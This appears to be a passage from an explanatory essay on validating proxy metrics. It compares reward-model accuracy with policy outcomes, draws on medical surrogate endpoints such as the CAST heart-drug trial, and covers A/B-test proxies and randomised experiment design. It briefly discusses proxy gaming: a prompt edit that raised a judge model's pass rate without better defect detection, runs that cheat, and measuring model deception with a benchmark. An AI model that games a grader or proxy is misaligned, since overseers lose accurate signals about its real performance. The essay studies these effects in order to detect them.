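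Small edits can have this effect in real systems too. Wahi describes a production system in which a change to a prompt raised a judge model's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained the judge's preferred vocabulary. The task was to identify defects, and the system's precision at doing so did not change.

### One point for each proxy

So far each proxy has stayed fixed while the candidates changed. Developers also have to choose which reward model to optimise against, and they rely on benchmarks that measure a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the better answer. To check this relationship, we can plot one point for each reward model, with its accuracy on the horizontal axis and the true score of the policy optimised against it on the vertical axis. A rising trend means that accuracy is a good guide to choosing a reward model, but it doesn't show how long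 to keep optimising against the one chosen.

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

For the best-of-n test, the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the resulting test scores was 0.87. The 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the reward models were independent, but it should be wider because Malik and colleagues trained many of them from a few base models and two main datasets.

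Using Tulu to generate the answers also helped. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, most of the 16 answers were already correct, so the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies where selection can make much difference.

They trained Tulu against 17 of the reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The results depended on whether the reward model came from the same model family as Tulu and had trained on similar prompts.

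| Reward models | Number | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, decent accuracy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, low accuracy | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Not matched | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the PPO score is 0.72. Without the three low-accuracy models, it is −0.72. Those three include models that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Excluding the same three reduces the best-of-16 correlation only from 0.92 to 0.66.

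The correlation is negative because it mixes two groups, and the unmatched reward models had high accuracy but poor PPO results. It doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Among the nine decent matched models, accuracy varied by 19 points but PPO scores stayed within 1.2 points of each other, so accuracy made no visible difference. The upper half of the leaderboards in the automated alignment project looks similar.

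A reward model's usefulness can depend heavily on the optimisation method. The most accurate of the 17 reward models, which scored 72.9 on the benchmark, gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling. But the policy trained against it with PPO scored 54.5, barely above the model's score before PPO. The reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a model from the Tulu family. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model as it is.

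Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, so the scores show policies at or near their peak. The plot can't show how far any policy would have declined with more training. A team without true scores at each checkpoint might end up with a worse policy.

### Why good selection need not mean good training

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the highest-scoring answer is always the best one available. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because an answer's probability rises in proportion to how much its reward exceeds the policy's average.

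Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a bad, a fair or a good answer. Reward model X scores these answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Reward model Y scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so it ranks the fair answer above the good one. X is better for best-of-n sampling, because it always selects a good answer if there is one among the samples. Y is better at the start of training, because it pushes the policy away from the bad answer 50 times as hard. With enough training, the policy would settle on the fair answer under Y and the good one under X, but developers may stop long before then.

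Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's answers to the same prompt. They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the training time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. With everything else equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum training time ten times longer.

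Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without adding any information, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy usually writes, and that its scores differ widely only for answers the policy almost never writes. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another.

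They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. The sixth was the true score, altered to have little spread but keep the correct order. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in true score after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
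|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

With only six reward models, these correlations are very uncertain. Fisher's interval for the 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98, and the interval for the −0.28 runs from −0.89 to 0.69. The researchers also built the sixth reward model to be perfectly accurate and slow, which pulls the accuracy correlations down. They say that accuracy won't always correlate negatively with the gain. The proof is the stronger evidence that accuracy isn't enough, and the experiment shows that the effect is large enough to matter in a realistic setting.

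Early in training, optimising some of the imperfect reward models raised the true score faster than optimising the true score directly, but those runs lost their advantage because they levelled off sooner. So the best reward model for a short run may not be the best for a long one, and in a plot with one point per reward model, the order of the points can depend on when the researchers measure the policies.

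High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains did not carry over to the true score.

Training also takes a policy further from its starting point than best-of-16 sampling does. An answer the starting model would write once in a million attempts will almost never appear among 16 samples, but reinforcement learning can make it common over many rounds. The reward model's accuracy on the starting model's answers then no longer measures its accuracy on the answers it has to judge.

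### A benchmark validated on six reward models

The same comparison can look much more convincing than it is when it includes few reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 pairs of answers to test whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Both answers in a pair are of good general quality, but only one meets that user's stated needs. The best reward model tested was less than 76% accurate in every subject area.

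To check the benchmark, Ma and colleagues used six reward models from two families to optimise a small policy with 0.5 billion parameters. A separate judge model then scored the policy's answers against each user's needs. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, and they call the benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

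The evidence is too weak for that. Putting six reward models in random order would give a rank correlation of at least 0.37 about one time in four, and at least 0.26 about one time in three. Ma and colleagues describe the rankings as statistically robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs in each subject area, to within about three percentage points. But this precision only locates the six existing points and doesn't show where a seventh reward model would fall.

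They also report NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most of its weight to the top place. It reaches 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO. With six models and their formula, a random order averages 0.70, or 0.94 if the right model happens to come first. The high values therefore reflect one correct placement, since the benchmark put the best reward model first but the second-best last.

That reward model, internlm2-1.8b, had an average accuracy of 54% on the benchmark, little better than guessing, but came second of the six with both methods. One possible reason is that Gemini-3-Flash, a much stronger model, wrote the benchmark's answers. The ability to rank those answers may have little to do with the ability to rank a very small policy's answers. Accuracy on other models' answers was also a poor guide in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

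The difference between selection and training is clearer in the raw scores than in the correlations. Ma and colleagues measured each reward model in three subject areas, which gives 18 results for each method. All 18 best-of-16 results were better than the untrained policy. After PPO, seven of the 18 were worse than the untrained policy, some of them close to zero, although the highest average score was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for best-of-16. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, so nothing in the reward discouraged the policy from moving far from its starting point. Testing these reward models only with best-of-16 sampling would have given no warning of those failures.

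## What can a correlation across runs establish, and what can it not?

A high correlation between proxy gains and true gains can be used to support several claims, some of which need much more evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The proxy ranked these candidates well | True scores for these candidates, precise enough to tell them apart |
| The proxy will rank the next candidates from the same process well | Several independent runs, ideally with the proxy fixed before the new true scores arrive |
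| The proxy will work with a new optimiser, model or task | Results from many different optimisers, models or tasks |
| Raising the proxy makes the true score rise | An experiment in which chance decides how hard each run pushes the proxy |

In the ten-run example, the proxy ordered 33 of 45 pairs correctly. If the audits were exact, this is a fact about those ten runs. The wide confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.90, matters once the team wants to use the proxy on an eleventh run.

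For a claim about new settings, the sample size is the number of settings, however many runs each contains. Suppose a proxy has worked in all ten settings where people tried it. Even if those ten were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in other settings would be 26%.

The causal claim is about what happens when someone acts on the proxy, and more runs of the same kind may never settle it. Proving it also wouldn't necessarily prove the other claims. For example, an experiment could show that raising a benchmark score makes one small model safer but leave open whether the same is true of a larger one.

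### How a common cause produces a correlation

Suppose a team tests many existing language models on a deception benchmark and in an audit. More capable models do better on both because they understand the questions and scenarios better. In an invented example, capability has a standard deviation of 2, and each score also depends on an independent quirk of the model with a standard deviation of 1:

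benchmark score = capability + first quirk

audit score = capability + second quirk

The correlation between the scores and the slope are both 0.8. This correlation won't shrink if the team measures more carefully, unlike one that comes from shared measurement error. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for choosing among these models. But suppose the team trains one model on the benchmark's question format and raises its score by 5 points without changing its capability. The fitted line predicts a 4-point rise in the audit score, but the audit score stays the same.

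Training time can be a common cause too, because many scores rise together as training continues.

The team could adjust for capability with a partial correlation. In this example, a perfect measure of capability would bring the partial correlation to zero, the correct value. But if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the partial correlation is still 0.44, which a reader could easily mistake for a direct effect.

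### Drugs that improved the proxy and increased deaths

Medical researchers worked on this problem first. A trial that waits for deaths takes years, so they often use a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and their main example is a group of heart drugs.

Patients with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the irregular beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for severe cases. Eventually, more than 200,000 people a year took them in the United States, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

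The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people who had survived a heart attack. It randomly assigned patients to drug or placebo only if their irregular beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the proxy had improved in all of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death.

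Nobody knows exactly why the drugs did harm. Irregular beats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would do little good. The drugs may also have harmed the heart in some other way. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended effects the most important reason surrogates fail.

Whether a better proxy score helps can also depend on the method used to achieve it. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several drugs. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Similarly, two training methods could raise a benchmark score by the same amount and have opposite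 effects in an audit.

Randomised trials also have limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have applied the CAST result too widely, to people with forms of heart disease that the trial didn't include.

### Patients and trials

A surrogate correlates with survival across patients if people with better surrogate values live longer, and across trials if treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) explains that regulators want both kinds of evidence, and gives cancer screening as an example. Cancer stage predicts survival well across patients, because people whose cancer is advanced at diagnosis are much more likely to die of it. But researchers still disagree about whether a screening programme that reduces advanced cases will reduce deaths to match.

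A chart of existing language models from different developers is like a comparison across patients, because the models differ in many ways that nobody controlled. A chart of gains from a shared baseline is closer to a comparison across trials. Each point comes from applying one method to the same starting model, so the change in each score is an effect of that method, apart from noise.

The line through the points shows a correlation that may not be causal, because nobody chose at random which methods would have large proxy gains. For example, methods that use more training data might do better on both scores. A new method that raises the proxy in some other way could then fall far from the line.

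### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined what would allow researchers to use a surrogate in place of the true endpoint. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint, the main conditions are:

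P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first condition means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve your prediction of the outcome. The second means that the surrogate helps predict the outcome. Researchers often check the first condition by fitting a regression that predicts the outcome from the treatment, then adding the surrogate. If the surrogate captures the whole effect, the treatment's coefficient should drop to zero.

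A small example shows why correlation alone isn't enough. The figures are invented, with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Irregular beats suppressed | Irregular beats not suppressed | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 4 deaths among 200 (2%) | 40 deaths among 800 (5%) | 44 deaths |
| Drug | 48 deaths among 800 (6%) | 30 deaths among 200 (15%) | 78 deaths |

In both the drug and placebo groups, patients with suppressed beats die less often than other patients. The drug quadruples the number of patients with suppressed beats, yet deaths rise from 44 to 78. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcomes worse. Prentice's first condition fails here because, among patients with suppressed beats, 6% die on the drug and only 2% on placebo.

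The paradox can occur even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on both a benchmark and an audit. A new training method changes their benchmark scores to 15, 25 and 35 and their audit scores to 5, 15 and 25. The correlation is 1 both before and after training, and 0.83 over all six points, but the method lowered every audit score.

Prentice's first condition is hard to verify. A trial may find no significant remaining effect of the treatment only because the trial is too small, a problem that *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes as a lack of power. Meeting the condition also doesn't prove causation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not the same as holding the surrogate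 fixed in an experiment. A patient whose heartbeat is regular without a drug may have a healthier heart than one who needs the drug to keep it regular.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

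### Predicting one treatment effect from another

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed in 2000 that researchers combine many trials instead of trying to prove that a surrogate captures everything in one. Their method works roughly like this:

1. In each trial, estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint.
2. Allow for those effects, then measure how closely the two endpoints go together across patients.
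3. Across trials, fit a line that predicts the effect on the true endpoint from the effect on the surrogate.
4. Calculate the trial-level R², the share of the variation in true effects that the line explains.

If the trial-level R² is close to 1, researchers can predict a similar treatment's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate. If we treat each run in the ten-run example as a trial, the R² is 0.624², or 0.39.

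The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest proxy gain for which the 95% prediction interval for the true gain excludes zero. In the ten-run example, a proxy gain of 5.5 predicts a true gain of 5.5 ± 6.1, which could be a loss. At a proxy gain of about 6.5, the bottom of the interval reaches zero, so a new run with a larger proxy gain should beat the baseline. Adding more runs would make the fitted line more certain, but it wouldn't remove the scatter around the line, so the threshold would not fall to zero.

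This rule depends on the line matching the shape of the data. For a proxy gain of 15, the same line predicts a true gain between about 3 and 20, even though true gains fell steadily over the four runs with the highest proxy gains.

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes a strict standard set by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less. By Fisher's formula, a team would need about 15 independent runs to meet the 0.85 threshold if it observed a correlation of 0.95, and about 86 if it observed 0.90.

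According to the same article, researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each line of treatment (whether patients receive the drug first or after others have failed). An AI team that follows this principle would recheck its proxy whenever it changes the optimiser or the type of model.

### How often surrogates predict survival

Many surrogates in use would not meet the German standard. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (2015) collected 65 trial-level correlations between cancer surrogates and survival. Of these, 34 were 0.7 or lower, 16 were between 0.7 and 0.85, and 15 were 0.85 or higher. Every validation study used only some of the available trials.

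*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, a more recent review of colorectal cancer studies published up to mid-2024, found 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival. Only disease-free survival, which measures how long patients live without the cancer returning, had consistently strong evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. Tumour shrinkage and the time until the cancer grows were weak surrogates once the cancer had spread. A surrogate can therefore work very well, but the success of one surrogate at one stage of a disease is weak evidence that a different surrogate will work at another stage.

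*Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review of cancer drugs that regulators had approved on the basis of surrogates, in which only 14% had shown longer survival in later follow-up. Some of the other 86% may also have extended life, but in studies too small or too short to detect the benefit.

For many surrogates, nobody has combined the trials that would show how good they are. A team led by Joshua Wallach at Emory University looked for evidence on 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 59% of the surrogates, the team found no analysis combining results from several trials, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*. Decisions about drugs often lack this measurement too. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examined 18 British appraisals of cancer drugs and found a reported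 measure of association for only six of the 37 surrogates discussed.

### Online experiments

Technology companies have an advantage over medical researchers because they can run hundreds of similar randomised experiments. Each A/B test gives one data point, which pairs a product change's effect on the proxy with its effect on the north star metric.

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics*, by a team including Google researchers, analyzes more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system. The true score, or "north star," was the number of daily active users, averaged over the last week of a 30-day experiment. The researchers judged each possible proxy by its sensitivity (how often it showed a significant effect) and its correlation with the north star. More sensitive metrics tended to have lower correlations, so the researchers searched for weighted averages of existing metrics that were "Pareto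 optimal," meaning that no other weighting could improve one property without making the other worse.

The researchers then tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 related experiments over the next six months. It detected significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star did. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy also did in 72% of cases, and the short-term north star in about 40%. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction, though the researchers had seen such reversals in other analyses, in fewer than 1% of experiments.

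This is good evidence that the proxy will work on the next experiments from the same process, because the researchers built it before the new results came in. The comparison of directions covers only experiments in which the north star moved measurably. For the others, the researchers found that, on average, decisions based on the proxy would still be good for the north star.

Tripuraneni and colleagues allow the best proxy to depend on the size of the experiment. Their measure of quality, the correlation between the measured proxy effect and the true north-star effect, can be written as:

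quality = real correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of real proxy effects)

In an invented example, proxy A has a real correlation of 0.9 with the north star metric but is noisy, while proxy B has a real correlation of 0.6 and is much less noisy.

| | Quality in a small experiment | Quality with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Proxy B | 0.54 | 0.60 |

A company should use B for the small experiment and A for the large one. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore combined three metrics with weights that changed with the number of users. They used a statistical model to estimate the real effects separately from noise, including noise the metrics share. They fitted the proxy to part of their 307 tests and evaluated it on the rest. Its quality was 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single metric.

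A proxy with a quality of 0.30 can still be useful. Their formula implies that it would get the direction of the true effect right in about 60% of experiments, if the effects centre on zero and follow bell curves. Many of its mistakes would be on changes that hardly matter. Under the same assumptions, a company that launched every change with a positive proxy effect would get 30% of the benefit it could get with perfect knowledge.

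Chou and colleagues measure this benefit directly. They ask how much the north star would have gained in total if the company had used a given decision rule in all its past experiments. They call this total the cumulative return. They applied the method to 123 past Netflix tests and compared three rules:

- Launch the version with the largest significant gain on the old proxy.
- Launch the version with the largest significant gain on a new proxy.
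- Launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, provided that its gain on either proxy is significant.

The either-proxy rule looked far better than the rule using only the new proxy when Chou and colleagues used the same users to choose each winner and to measure its effect, but the two rules looked about equally good when they split the users between these two tasks. They estimated that the either-proxy rule would have increased the cumulative return by at least 33% compared with the old rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence is suggestive but narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and the change was easy to make.

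### Will future experiments resemble past ones?

These methods all rely on past experiments being a good guide to future ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in all experiments are independent draws from one distribution. They call this a strong assumption that doesn't suit every application, but they found no significant evidence against it in their own data, either from experience or from various tests. Their cross-validation adds little reassurance, because the held-out experiments come from the same collection. The six months of later experiments in *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* are a better check.

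Chou and colleagues chose their 123 tests because the tests resembled those that the new proxy would help decide. They also assume that launching one change does not alter the benefit of another. That assumption would fail if, for example, two teams built versions of the same feature. They consider it reasonable at Netflix, where most changes are modest, affect different parts of the business and are planned far in advance.

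Adopting a proxy can change how well it predicts the north star. The past tests came from teams that were trying to improve the old metrics. Once teams know that launches depend on the new proxy, they may start designing changes that raise it without helping the north star. Data from before the switch can't show how often this will happen.

*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* recommends refitting the proxy to recent experiments, which the researchers do every five or six months. It also recommends a long-term "holdback", a group of users who don't receive any of the changes launched because of the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else shows whether those changes, taken together, helped the north star. The comparison covers any changes that teams designed with the proxy in mind, so it tests the proxy as people use it. It doesn't show whether another proxy would have led to better launches.

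### A randomised test of the optimiser

To find out whether optimising a proxy improves the true score, a team can assign whole runs at random to different proxies or different strengths of optimisation. It could proceed like this:

1. Give every run the same starting model and tools, and decide in advance how to measure the true score.
2. Let chance decide which proxy each run will optimise and for how long.
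3. Keep the runs separate, with no shared leaderboard or notes.
4. Take the candidate with the highest score on the assigned proxy from each run.
5. Audit these candidates without telling the evaluators which group they came from, and compare the groups' average true scores.

The team should count every run in the group it was randomly assigned to, including runs that crash or involve cheating. If strong optimisation causes more failures, dropping the failed runs would make it look better than it is. The plan can specify, for example, that a run that produces no usable model gets the untrained model's score.

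One of the proxies should be unrelated to the true score. Suppose the untrained model deceives in 40 of 100 conversations, and some runs optimise a deception benchmark while others use the same amount of computation to optimise a spelling test.

| Proxy optimised | Length of run | Gap closed on the deception benchmark | Deceptions in 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling test | Short | 5% | 36 |
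| Spelling test | Long | 15% | 30 |
| Deception benchmark | Short | 30% | 31 |
| Deception benchmark | Long | 60% | 24 |

Over the four groups, the correlation between the benchmark gain and the reduction in deceptions is 0.92. Optimising the deception benchmark leads to five or six fewer deceptions than optimising the spelling test for the same time. But longer runs also lead to fewer deceptions than shorter ones, by seven with the deception benchmark and by six with the spelling test, so most of the benefit of a longer run comes from the extra training, whichever proxy the team uses.

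A team that looked only at the runs on the deception benchmark would see 30 more points of the gap closed and seven fewer deceptions, or 0.23 fewer deceptions per point. Subtracting the changes in the spelling group leaves 20 more points and one fewer deception, or 0.05 fewer per point. This smaller figure measures the effect of the benchmark score only if extra training has the same general benefits in both groups. Comparing randomly assigned groups doesn't require that assumption, as long as the team describes the result as the effect of choosing a proxy or a run length.

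Such an experiment needs many runs. Suppose runs with identical settings differ by a standard deviation of six deceptions, including audit noise. The team would then need about 45 runs in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five deceptions between the two proxies. Detecting a difference of five in how much the two proxies benefit from longer runs would take about 180 runs. A difference of one, as in the table, would be far too small to detect with that many runs.

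The jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues came close to this design, with three teams optimising different benchmarks. But each benchmark had only one team, so differences between the proxies could have come from differences between the teams. Smith planned ten runs for each of ten versions of an agent, so experiments with about 100 runs are feasible when each run needs few resources.

To learn when to stop optimising, a team should randomly assign runs to at least three strengths of optimisation. If deceptions fell from 40 to 30 after a short run and to 22 after a medium one, but rose back to 30 after a long one, a team that compared only short and long runs would see no effect from the extra optimisation.
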